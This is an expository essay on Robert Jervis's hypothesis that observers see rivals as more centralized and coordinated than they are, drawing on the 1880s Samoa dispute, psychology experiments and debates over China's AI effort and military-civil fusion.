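# Seeing Adversaries as More Coordinated Than They Are: Jervis's Hypothesis and Its Use in AI Competition

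## Jervis's claim and the historical cases behind it

Overperception of centralization is the error of judging another group's behaviour to be more centrally directed, planned and coordinated than it is. For example, a government might mistake a skirmish started by a nervous lieutenant for the first step of a plan. The idea comes from international relations research on how leaders perceive and misperceive other states. It matters for AI competition because American officials have to judge how closely China's companies, ministries and army work together, and the people who run an AI company have to make a similar judgement about their rivals.

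In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed a series of hypotheses about the mistakes leaders make in reading other states. Hypothesis 9 is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as more "centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Jervis returned to the subject in a chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, new edition 2017) called "Perceptions of Centralization", where the wording is "centralized, planned, and coordinated".

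Jervis's claim describes several errors, and an observer can make one without the others. Observers fit too many events into one pattern and hesitate to admit that an incident has nothing to do with their theory of the rival. They overestimate how much people on the other side agree with one another. They also give too little weight to influences on policy such as bargaining between departments, internal misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore their instructions. For example, an analyst may know that a rival's generals and diplomats detest each other and still assume that a stray patrol was ordered from the top.

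The 1968 article contains all of this, along with the causes and diplomatic cases that Jervis offered for it. The 1976 chapter widens the claim. Matt Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of study notes from a US Air Force school, quotes the chapter's main sentences with page numbers. In them, Jervis adds accidents, coincidences and stupidity to the things that observers miss. He also applies the claim to the observer's own government. Leaders know that their own policies result from bargaining, he wrote, but once they have settled on a policy, they assume that their agents are carrying it out unless they have evidence to the contrary.

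The error is easy to confuse with the unitary actor assumption. Scholars often deliberately treat a state or organisation as a unitary actor, meaning one with a single mind and set of aims. Someone who models an arms race as a two-player game knows that each "player" is really millions of people, and the simplification is a good one if the model's predictions hold. Jervis was writing about people who face a real rival, believe that its conduct comes from a single plan, and act on that belief. An official can come to believe this by borrowing the scholars' model and forgetting what it leaves out.

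Seeing a rival as more centralized than it is also differs from seeing it as more hostile than it is, which Jervis made a separate hypothesis (number 8). A rival can look both united and friendly. But the two errors reinforce each other, since an observer who thinks every act is deliberate will take offence at more of them.

### Where the error comes from

Jervis's main explanation is that outsiders do not know how another state makes its decisions. They see the policy but not the meetings and bargaining that produced it, so they must infer the reason from the outcome. The simplest inference is that the state had a purpose that the outcome would serve. Jervis pointed out that people do this even though they know the same kind of analysis could not explain their own government's policies.

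The wish for a coherent story also leads people to see more coordination than there is. People fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous, as evidence about another state's intentions nearly always is. Richards Heuer, who wrote for intelligence analysts, developed this point in the CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999). He argued that analysts, much like historians, build a story from fragments and judge it partly by its coherence. Blunders and badly executed orders are hard to fit into such a story, and evidence of them seldom arrives in time to be useful.

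One of Heuer's illustrations is wartime London. Residents worked out explanations for the pattern of German bombing and sometimes decided where to live on the strength of them, but a postwar examination found that the clustering of hits was close to random. The Germans presumably were aiming at something. Their purposes changed over time, though, and they did not always achieve them, so the sum of many purposeful acts looked much like chance. (Psychologists study a close relative of this under the name intentionality bias, the tendency to read an action or its outcome as intended when it may have been an accident or a side effect.)

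Heuer thought that analysts and policymakers overestimate how predictable other countries are because they assume foreign governments follow coherent plans, and anyone who works out such a plan can predict the next step. In his view, analysts know that accident and bureaucratic bargaining produce many outcomes, but they have trouble working that knowledge into their explanations. He did not think most analysts were prone to conspiracy theories, though he presumed that the bias colours their judgements in many small ways. His chapter should not count as independent evidence for Jervis's claim, because its key sentence on the subject is a quotation from Jervis's 1976 book and Heuer offers no separate count of analysts' errors about centralization.

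Jervis's Hypothesis 10 adds a further cause. A government learns most of what it knows about another government's policy from that government's foreign office, so it tends to mistake the foreign office's position for that of the whole government. In 1918, when the Allies were considering military intervention in Siberia, Allied governments wrongly came to believe that Japan was preparing to act there with British and French agreement alone, whether or not the United States consented. Jervis, drawing on the diplomat and historian George Kennan, attributes this mistake partly to the Allied ambassadors having talked mostly with Japan's foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority of Japanese leaders in favour of that course.

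Jervis suspected that something similar happened in the 1960s with the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposal for a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet. America's allies may have overestimated Washington's commitment to it because they dealt mostly with the American officials who supported it most strongly.

In his other example under Hypothesis 10, observers made the opposite mistake and missed plans that did exist. States that tried to learn about Nazi foreign policy from German diplomats were often misled, because those diplomats generally did not know Hitler's plans or did not sympathise with them. Hearing from one part of a government can therefore lead outsiders to see a plan that the government as a whole has not adopted, or to miss one that its leader has.

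Jervis thought the error also occurred outside diplomacy. In a footnote, he cited work on labour disputes in which each side may wrongly believe that someone higher up controls the other, with managers suspecting the union's international office and the union suspecting company headquarters. He also cited a study of the US House of Representatives in which Democratic and Republican members each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united. This last example is minor, but unlike in the diplomatic cases, the error can be shown without archival evidence, because if each party thinks the other is more united, at least one must be mistaken.

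### Samoa, 1886 to 1889

Jervis's fullest example on this point is the dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa. He used it to illustrate a related hypothesis, number 7, that actions can convey the wrong message because they do not turn out as planned. In his account, the two governments were trying to settle their differences while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government grew more suspicious because it tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were expressing official policy. Readers can check this account against the diplomatic correspondence.

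The United States, Germany and Britain all had treaty rights in the kingdom of Samoa and kept consuls at the port of Apia. Private and official business overlapped there. According to the history *Pacific Strife*, Theodore Weber, the local manager of the German trading firm Godeffroy & Sohn, also represented the German government during his first years on the islands. In 1884 Germany forced an agreement on the Samoans that would have put the islands largely under its control. It then recognised a rebel chief, Tamasese, against King Malietoa, whom the United States supported.

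In May 1886 the American consul in Samoa, Berthold Greenebaum, proclaimed an American protectorate and raised the American flag above the Samoan one. He acted on his own responsibility, according to *Harold Marsh Sewall*, an article about a later consul, and his government disavowed the act. The following year Germany went to war with Malietoa, the Samoan king, and deposed him. Sewall, by then consul-general, proclaimed that the United States still considered Malietoa king. According to the German account, he also took the keys of the Apia jail one night and released a prisoner himself.

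If Jervis's description is right, the German chancellor, Bismarck, should have treated Sewall as speaking for Washington, but at least in writing he did nearly the opposite. In *Prince von Bismarck to Baron von Zedtwitz*, a note his envoy left at the State Department in December 1887, Bismarck reviewed seven years of complaints against four American consuls and found no commercial rivalry that would explain them. He supposed the trouble lay in the consuls' "personal disposition" rather than their instructions, and he asked the American secretary of state, Thomas Bayard, to help him look into it.

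This may have been tact, since blaming a consul lets the other government drop him without losing face. Bismarck would have had good reason to write the same words even if he privately suspected Bayard. His treatment of his own side fits Jervis's hypothesis better. He took the reports of his men in Apia at face value, and he never suggested in the note that these men might have provoked the Americans.

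A second war followed, between Tamasese and another chief, Mataafa, and in December 1888 Mataafa's men fought a German landing party. The German envoy read his government's account of the fight to Bayard on 10 January 1889, and Bayard recorded it in his reply, *Mr. Bayard to Count von Arco-Valley*. According to this account, the Samoans attacked under the command of Klein, an American journalist. The novelist Stevenson, in *The Works of Robert Louis Stevenson*, flatly denied that Klein had any share in the command, but thought Klein had probably spoken excitedly and inflamed his hearers. If Stevenson was right, the Germans had treated an excited bystander as a commander, a small example of the error Jervis had in mind.

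Meanwhile, the two governments were moving toward agreement. In mid-January the German government approved Bayard's proposals for preventing clashes between Germans and Americans, and Bayard confirmed that the American consul-general had instructions to stay neutral between the Samoan factions. Then on 31 January a telegram reached Washington by way of Auckland, reporting that the German consul, Knappe, had declared Germany at war with Mataafa and Samoa under martial law.

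Bayard replied carefully that he did not know how the consul might interpret his own authority, and he quoted Bismarck's promise to respect American and British treaty rights. He instructed Pendleton, the American minister in Berlin, to say that the United States assumed German officials in Samoa would receive orders consistent with that promise. Pendleton reported on 1 February, in *Mr. Pendleton to Mr. Bayard*, that before he delivered the message, the German foreign secretary had told him that putting foreigners under martial law was contrary to instructions, and that the government regretted it and had rebuked the consul.

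Other evidence suggests that this was more than an excuse made to the Americans. Bismarck had telegraphed Knappe the day before that his demand for German administration of Samoa was outside his instructions, and had ordered him to withdraw it at once. In March an imperial decree changed the standing orders of German warship commanders. If a consul could not show that the foreign office had authorized his request, the commander now had to judge its legal and political aspects himself.

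So agents on both sides did exceed their orders. But the German government had already announced a state of war with Mataafa, as Bayard pointed out, so the war was not Knappe's invention. *The Samoan Question*, a newspaper report on a collection of dispatches that Germany published, describes a chancellor who tried to restrain his officials but had also sanctioned reprisals. An American who concluded in January 1889 that German violence in Samoa was German policy would have been partly right. The three powers settled the matter at a conference in Berlin and signed its General Act on 14 June 1889.

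The correspondence supports Jervis's account that the agents were unruly and that Bismarck trusted his own. It gives less support to the idea that each government assumed the other's consuls spoke for their government. In what they wrote to each other, both Bismarck and Bayard raised the possibility that the local consul was acting alone. Their private papers might differ, and Jervis gave the affair only a few sentences.

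### How much the assumption changes

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why an observer's belief about central control matters so much in a case like this one. Suppose a rival's central leadership is either hostile or peaceful, and the observer initially sees a 20% chance that it is hostile. In any month when the leadership controls events, it orders an incident with probability 0.6 if hostile and 0.1 if peaceful. In any month when local agents are in control, they cause an incident with probability 0.3, whatever the leadership wants.

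An observer who thinks the centre controls 90% of the rival's behaviour would put the chance of an incident at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57 if the centre is hostile and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12 if it is peaceful. By Bayes' rule, each incident therefore multiplies this observer's odds that the centre is hostile by 0.57 / 0.12 = 4.75. For a second observer, who thinks the centre controls only half of the behaviour, the chances are 0.45 and 0.20, so each incident multiplies the odds by 2.25.

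| Incidents in successive months | Belief in hostility if the centre controls 90% | Belief in hostility if the centre controls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| One | 54% | 36% |
| Two | 85% | 56% |
| Three | 96% | 74% |

Both observers saw the same events and reasoned correctly from what they believed. After three incidents, the first is nearly certain that the centre is hostile, while the second still thinks there is about a one in four chance that it is peaceful.

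The calculation assumes that, given the centre's aims, one incident does not change the probability of another. Samoa shows how this assumption can fail. One quarrelsome consul who stays in his post for two years can produce a run of incidents, and an observer who counts each as fresh evidence about his government will change their estimate too much, whichever column they start in.

The table also doesn't show which observer is right. If the centre does control 90% of what happens, the second observer is mistaken and will be far too slow to recognise a hostile rival. Jervis similarly wrote that leaders might not serve their own values by correcting for a tendency to overestimate hostility, because they may think the expected harm from needless tension is smaller than the expected harm from trusting a state that turns out to be an enemy.

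### The limits of historical cases

Jervis called his claims hypotheses, and the historical cases give them only limited support because he chose cases that illustrated his claims. On hostility, he made a rough comparison, writing that there "seem to be more cases" of leaders wrongly fearing a plot than of leaders lulled by an aggressor. This was an impression from wide reading, not a count. He made no such comparison for centralization.

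Estimating how often leaders overestimate a rival's coordination would require counting their correct judgements too, and nobody has done that. These would include cases where a leader correctly saw a rival as united, and cases where an official correctly guessed that a troublesome consul was acting alone, as Bismarck apparently did about Greenebaum. Such judgements cause no crisis, so historians have little reason to write about them.

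Hindsight is another difficulty, as Jervis acknowledged. He argued that scholars have often been too hard on people who turned out to be wrong, since the evidence at the time may have supported the mistaken view as well as the correct one, or better. Churchill read Hitler correctly and Chamberlain did not, but in Jervis's judgement both fitted ambiguous information to what they already believed. An observer who overrated a rival's unity may likewise have made the best guess available, in which case the mistake is not evidence of bias.

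It is also hard to know how united a rival really was. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis treated the perceptions of later scholars as the best available measure of reality. Those scholars depend on government files, which probably overstate disunity somewhat. Departments produce more paper when they quarrel than when they agree, and a government that wants to disown an act has good reason to record that nobody authorised it. Even where the misperception is certain, its effect on events has to be established separately. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thought it impossible to draw definitive conclusions about the impact of misperception on war.

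The difficulty is greatest for ongoing rivalries. Heuer writes in his CIA chapter that the full story becomes available only after the memoirs are written and the government documents are released. In the Samoan case, the German government published dispatches within months because it wanted its restraint known. But most governments and companies keep such papers closed for as long as the rivalry lasts.

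## What experiments show about reading intent and unity into others

Experiments can help separate bias from misleading evidence because the researcher decides what people see. Historical cases seldom allow this. The most direct test of Jervis's hypothesis would be to ask people how centralized they think a foreign government and their own government are, then compare their answers with how the two governments actually work. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis, with mixed results.

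### Seeing intention

One of these pieces is intentionality bias, the habit of seeing accidents and side effects as deliberate. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated something similar. He told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. Most people said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect was harmful, but that he had not helped it intentionally when the side effect was beneficial. Philosophers still argue about whether this is a mistake or just how people use the word "intentionally". In either case it matters for rivals, because they mostly notice each other's harmful side effects.

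Leaders rarely judge a rival alone, and critics of psychological theories of foreign policy have pointed out that a bias in individuals might disappear once several people discuss a decision. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments that tested this. The experiments covered biases that earlier researchers had linked to hawkish choices: intentionality bias, reactive devaluation (thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it), and the tendency to take bigger risks when facing a loss.

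In the experiments, groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Some groups were hierarchical and others had no one in charge, but neither structure significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups did about as well as more homogeneous ones and were marginally more likely to end in disagreement. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer added that groups sometimes seem to make worse decisions, because people may become more willing to gamble to avoid a loss when they decide together.

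So a government can't expect a meeting alone to get rid of intentionality bias. But failing to find a significant reduction doesn't show that there is none, and a group assembled for an experiment lacks specialists who have spent years studying a particular rival.

A later group experiment suggests that discussion may even make first impressions harder to change. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues asked people to judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. Nobody has tested whether judgements of unity work the same way, but if they do, a committee that starts out believing its rival is united will be slow to change its mind.

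Even a strong intentionality bias would not establish Jervis's hypothesis. Suppose a coastguard ship's steering fails and it rams a fishing boat. An observer with the bias will think the captain did it on purpose. To see more centralization than there is, the observer must also think the captain had orders from the capital. People can easily believe that an act was deliberate without believing that it was ordered from above. In his note to Bayard, Bismarck treated the American consuls in Samoa as acting deliberately but with almost no central direction.

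### Powerful enemies and similar strangers

Another group of experiments suggests that people are sometimes motivated to see their enemies as powerful. *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's idea that people are frightened because much of what can hurt them is random and beyond anyone's control. A single strong enemy is easier to live with, on this view, because people can at least identify it and perhaps defeat it.

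Four studies tested whether people see their enemies as more powerful when they feel less in control. In the first, people who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after being reminded of hazards in the outside world. In the second, reducing participants' sense of control over such hazards strengthened their belief in the conspiratorial power of a political enemy. According to Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*, participants considered statements about control and then gave their views on whether the opposing side was rigging voting machines.

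The third study showed that people were especially likely to credit an enemy with influence over events when society seemed disordered. In the fourth, Sullivan and colleagues found that people whose sense of control was under threat saw the outside world as less risky and felt more in control of their own lives when they thought about an enemy of uncertain power.

The voting-machine study comes closest to Jervis's subject, since rigging an election takes many people working together in secret. The other studies measured influence, which an enemy can have because it is rich, even if its departments work together badly. These studies also predate the large replication projects of the 2010s, in which many findings from social psychology turned out weaker than originally reported. Motro and Sullivan later extended the theory by studying the role of anger in *Could two negative emotions be a positive*,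 but they did not repeat the 2010 experiments.

If the theory is right, Jervis's error has a cause unrelated to ignorance of the enemy. People would overestimate an enemy most when their own society seemed to be falling apart, however much they knew about the enemy, so better intelligence would only partly correct the mistake.

Psychologists have also found, in many settings, that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. This fits Jervis's point that observers overestimate how much people on the other side agree. But people can act alike without coordinating, as when thousands of commuters leave home at eight without anyone organising them.

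### When the divisions are in plain view

If people overestimate a rival's coordination mainly out of ignorance, as Jervis thought, they should do so less often when the rival's internal disputes are public. The United States is a convenient test case because its political parties fight openly and foreign newspapers report it.

Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. A randomly chosen half first read four illustrated screens about political polarization in the United States. The screens were adapted from articles in the *People's Daily* and included the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The other half went straight to the questions.

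The people who had read about polarization were less likely to say that Republicans and Democrats agree sometimes or almost always. But they gave much the same answers as everyone else when asked whether the United States would become stronger or weaker, how active it would be in world affairs, and how assertive it would be toward China. They were no less confident in these predictions, and they did not want China to be more assertive in return. With about a thousand people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation, so any effect it missed was probably small.

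This could support Jervis, since the respondents accepted that Americans were divided and still treated American foreign policy as the work of a single actor. But they may have been right to do so. Myrick and Wang point out that the two parties agree more about foreign policy than about domestic policy, and particularly about the threat from China. Someone who knew this would also have expected the divisions to make little difference.

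Chinese commentary on the United States does not consistently exaggerate American unity either. In 2021, the state news agency Xinhua described the country as "plagued by growing domestic chaos". A Peking University scholar whom Myrick and Wang quote worried about the opposite of Jervis's error, warning that China should not underestimate America's ability to unify and pool its resources once fully mobilised. Governments have their own reasons to portray a rival as chaotic, especially if they want their citizens to prefer the system at home.

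Myrick and Wang also studied what governments did, using news-based records of actions by the foreign ministries and armed forces of eight American rivals, including China, Russia and Iran, for up to 60 days before and after the Capitol attack. They compared the change in each rival's behaviour toward the United States with the change in its behaviour toward other countries. The rivals became slightly more hostile to the United States, but the difference was statistically significant only in the comparisons covering five and ten days on either side of the attack. Most of the hostility was verbal. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, for instance, invited Americans to compare how they had described protests in Hong Kong with how they now described their own.

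This is weak evidence of how united those governments thought the United States was. A government could have thought Washington was in disarray and still decided that provoking an incoming president was a bad idea. The five-day result is also shaky, because Myrick and Wang found signs that the rivals' behaviour toward the United States and toward other countries may already have been following different trends before the attack.

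Citizens of friendly countries seem to change their expectations when they learn about American divisions. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom in August 2024. They asked each person to imagine the United States in 2028 and randomly varied the description. It presented the president as moderate or very partisan and the public as highly polarized or not very polarized. It also varied which party held the presidency and which held Congress, so that one party controlled both in some versions and control was split in others.

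The table gives the effect of each kind of division, in percentage points, on whether people felt favourable toward this government and on whether they thought its promise of protection against nuclear threats was reliable. (American respondents judged the promises made to allies.)

| Division described in the scenario | Favourable view of the US government | Promise of nuclear protection seen as reliable |
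|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Presidency and Congress split between parties | −8.7 | −4.0 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, and a smaller repeat with 1,590 Americans and Britons in June 2025 gave broadly similar results. The second column is more relevant here, because a person can dislike a divided government without expecting it to act differently. The fall in favourable views is therefore only weak evidence of how coordinated people thought the government was. The falls in perceived reliability are smaller, but the written answers suggest that at least some respondents were thinking about coordination. One wrote that a divided government "would not be able to agree on anything", and others expected slow decisions in a crisis.

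The two experiments differ too much to show that allies notice disunity and rivals ignore it. Myrick and Wang asked about the real United States, which their respondents already knew something about. Webley-Brown and Sukin described an imaginary government, defined divided government and polarization for their respondents, and dropped anyone who twice failed a comprehension check. They also asked about a promise to defend other countries, which depends more obviously on political will at home.

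The experiments show that people can recognise disunity in another country when someone points it out, and that they sometimes use it to predict what the country will do. One would expect this if the error comes mostly from ignorance. But the Chinese results suggest that information about quarrels may not be enough, because the observer also has to decide whether the quarrels affect the policy at issue. Outsiders are much less likely to hear about a fight between the navy and the foreign ministry, which probably affects how the navy behaves, than about a fight over taxes, which may not.

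Both experiments also concern an unusually open country. Jervis's explanation implies that the error should be worst when people judge governments and companies that keep their disagreements private, but neither experiment examined such a case.

### The limits of the experiments

Most participants in this research are ordinary citizens, while Jervis was writing about decision makers. This difference may matter less than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and members of the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Still, one might expect officials to differ from the public on this question, because ignorance is supposed to be the main cause of the error, and an official who reads intelligence reports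 on a rival every morning knows things that a survey respondent doesn't.

The scenarios are also short. A survey respondent may learn three or four facts about a government, including that it is divided, whereas an official has hundreds to weigh. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Kertzer and colleagues reran a range of survey experiments with different amounts of background. Presenting a scenario as hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding context weakened the effects. The percentages in the table above may therefore overstate how much news of American divisions would change people's minds in ordinary life.

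The hardest problem is the lack of a correct answer against which to check people's perceptions. Myrick and Wang could show that reading about polarization changed what people said about the parties, but not which group of respondents was closer to the truth. Other foreign policy research has been able to measure accuracy. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and colleagues used seven paired surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public to compare what elites thought the public believed with what it actually believed. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. But when Kertzer and two co-authors made a similar comparison in 2021, they found that Americans' stereotypes about the parties' foreign policy views were fairly accurate.

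Researchers could test Jervis's hypothesis by asking officials in two rival governments how often their own departments disagree or ignore instructions, and then asking each side to guess the other's answers. However, few governments would let their officials take part.

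## Is China's AI effort as coordinated as the race narrative says?

In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that China had made several efforts to keep its access to advanced AI chips, including smuggling, buying chips that performed just under the legal limit, and investing in the domestic chip industry. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, wrote to the Center to object that no single "China" had done all this. Smugglers did the smuggling, and various Chinese companies bought the chips under the limit, which the American company Nvidia had designed so that it could sell them legally. The government was responsible only for the investment.

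The Center agreed that its use of "China" was ambiguous and made the passage more specific. The quick correction suggests that its writers had used the word carelessly and did not really believe in a single Chinese actor. But readers who know less about China may take such a sentence literally. One commenter on Sourbut's objection thought that this kind of language leads people to overestimate coordination among foreign governments, companies and individuals. When Americans read that "the US" did something, they can imagine the quarrels between agencies and parties behind it, but they are less likely to do so for China. This is close to Jervis's explanation, that outsiders do not see how another government reaches its decisions.

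The same commenter thought Sourbut had gone too far the other way by writing that nations were plainly not meaningful players in AI development, since governments impose export controls and subsidise chip factories. Sourbut replied that he meant only that governments had made a few large economic interventions, while companies decided what to build.

### The race narrative and its critics

In the AI race narrative, the United States and China, each acting as a single contestant, compete to reach the most powerful AI first. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company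 needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

By 2025 the race narrative was common in Washington. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration that January, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win the AI war. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's planned AI strategy. The strategy, which the White House published that summer, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

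Critics answer that the Chinese government is not running this race. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that Chinese leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. Their main national blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing AGI. Some Chinese executives do want to build it, including the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. But Chinese scientists disagree about how to do so, and several prominent ones think AGI will need a body.

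Most of this evidence concerns what Chinese leaders want and reveals little about how well they coordinate. A government could direct its companies tightly even if its goal were to put AI in factories. Computing power is a better test of coordination, because a state project to build AGI would have to gather chips that separate companies now hold. The article reports no concerted move by Beijing to gather them. Its author is co-writing a paper against the race narrative, so the selection of evidence is probably not neutral.

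It is also unclear how many people who repeat the narrative believe it. An executive who exaggerates a rival's unity to win a contract does not misperceive it, but the officials who listen may. The American side is hardly unified either. Nvidia has called export controls on chips misguided, while the AI company Anthropic has asked for tighter ones.

### Military-civil fusion: the claims and the law

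American officials have made their strongest claims about Chinese unity when discussing military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of increasing civil-military integration. Civil-military integration is the degree to which a country's defence and commercial industries share technology, facilities, people and money.

In *Coalitions of Caution*, a speech he gave as an assistant secretary of state, Ford (2018) argued that if China can access a technology in any way and officials there think their military could use it, one can be quite sure the military will get it. He said there was "essentially no reliable distinction between civilian and military end users". By this reasoning, American export officials should ask whether an item could help anyone in China strengthen the military, instead of focusing mainly on who is buying it and why.

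Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai examined this view and listed four myths in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

| Claim in the American debate | Kania and Laskai's answer |
|---|---|
| Fusion is new and unique to Xi Jinping | Chinese leaders have pursued versions of it since at least the early 1980s, with limited progress |
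| Fusion gives China a clear, perhaps decisive, advantage | The strategy is at an early stage, and the United States has the better record of civil-military cooperation |
| Chinese law obliges companies to take part | No such law appears to exist, and officials rely more on incentives than on coercion |
| Nearly every Chinese company already takes part | Only a limited share of high-tech companies openly support the military |

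Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo both said that Chinese law required companies to share technology with the military. The investor Peter Thiel said that an amendment to China's constitution required all research to be shared with the military. Kania and Laskai traced Thiel's claim to a 2017 amendment to the constitution of the Communist Party. That document binds only party members and lists military-civil fusion among the strategies they are to carry out.

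Other Chinese laws impose vague duties to help with national security, and the state can pressure a company without any law. But Chinese experts complained that military-civil fusion lacked an adequate legal basis. An American who mistook the party's constitution for the country's would have overestimated how much fusion was taking place, out of the kind of ignorance Jervis described.

### How integrated is China?

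In 2019, Chinese experts estimated that 2% of China's private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. CNAS's brief also describes procurement rules that work against military-civil fusion. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong, cannot get the licences they need to participate fully, which excludes many of the country's leading technology companies unless officials make an exception.

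The 2% figure is hard to interpret alone, because most American technology companies don't work for the Pentagon either, and a military needs only a small share of companies if they are the right ones. A comparison between countries is more useful. In a 2025 study of civil-military integration, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that China lags well behind the United States. He also checked his measure against Soviet data. The Soviet Union is the usual example of a strong defence industry separated from a weak civilian economy, so a measure that rated it as well integrated would be suspect.

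Many Chinese analysts would agree with Ding's ranking. They use the term military-civil fusion for the American system too, and Kania and Laskai report that Chinese leaders and experts consider the United States the most fused country. Chinese reporters have described the Pentagon and Silicon Valley as "hand in hand", while American security officials complain that the two are too far apart.

So observers in each country have seen the other as more united. As with the two parties in the House of Representatives, at most one side can be right. If Ding's ranking is correct, the Chinese analysts are right. They may have other reasons for their view, though, since praising the American system is a safe way to ask for reforms at home.

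Companies can also be closely integrated with a military without central direction. American companies, for example, work closely with the Pentagon because they compete for its contracts and can sue if it cheats them. Ding's result therefore counts against Ford's claim that technology flows freely from Chinese companies to the army, but it is weaker evidence about whether Chinese companies follow a common plan.

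### The case against complacency

CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* (2021) soon replied to the sceptics in *Foreign Policy*. It opens with a Reuters report that BGI Group, the world's largest genomics company, was collaborating with the Chinese military. It argues that Chinese civilian organisations already support the military in many ways, so if military-civil fusion is still incomplete, a complete version could be catastrophic for the United States and its allies. Kania and Laskai did not deny the danger, writing in Defense One (2021) that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

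Two years later, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that fusion was probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives in scope and scale, though she expected it to fall short of the seamless integration that party leaders want. But she reminded the commission that American defence experts had often assumed the Chinese military would not be innovative, and that it had kept exceeding their expectations. People who correct for the error Jervis described could underestimate the Chinese military again.

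Kania's 2023 judgement is compatible with Ding's finding, because Ding measured how integrated each country is, while Kania described the size of a programme. China could spend more than the United States on integration and still be less integrated. By 2021, for example, China had over 35 fusion investment funds, which were expected to total more than $68.5 billion. But some funds apparently did not spend what they had raised, or claimed to have raised more than they had.

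The best recent evidence on AI comes from military contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and focuses on the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were what the paper calls nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions.

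This makes the 2021 picture of an army cut off from private technology companies look dated. Individually, the older suppliers still matter most, since 11 of the top 15 contract winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The contracts in the data are also small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices with a published value, which total $535.5 million. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts and warn that many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

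McFaul and colleagues' data fit a competitive market at least as well as a central plan. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid for the contracts, 1,560 won at least one. They think companies bid even for small jobs because winning can lead to subsidies, a better reputation and more profitable private contracts. They are unsure whether the fusion policy caused the trend. The army may just have started buying more AI at a time when more companies were selling it.

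### What the state could compel and what it coordinates

Much of this dispute comes from failing to separate what Chinese leaders want, what they could force a company to do, and what they coordinate now. Their goal is fairly clear. Xi has repeatedly called for an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to build it.

The Chinese state also has considerable power to compel companies. *Foreign Policy* reported a former senior CIA official as saying that the internet company Tencent did not take orders from the security ministry but would help the security services whenever they needed it.

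Chinese companies sometimes resist government requests for data. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi was reluctant at first and then provided it on paper, which made the data much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. Kania and Laskai, who report both cases, did not take them as proof of real autonomy, and later events support their caution. Within eighteen months of their brief, regulators had fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion and Didi about $1.2 billion.

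But fines are better at stopping a company from doing something than at getting thousands of companies to build a weapon together. A modern military system can have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, according to CNAS's brief. In her later testimony, Kania called coerced technology transfer feasible but unlikely to work as a systematic solution.

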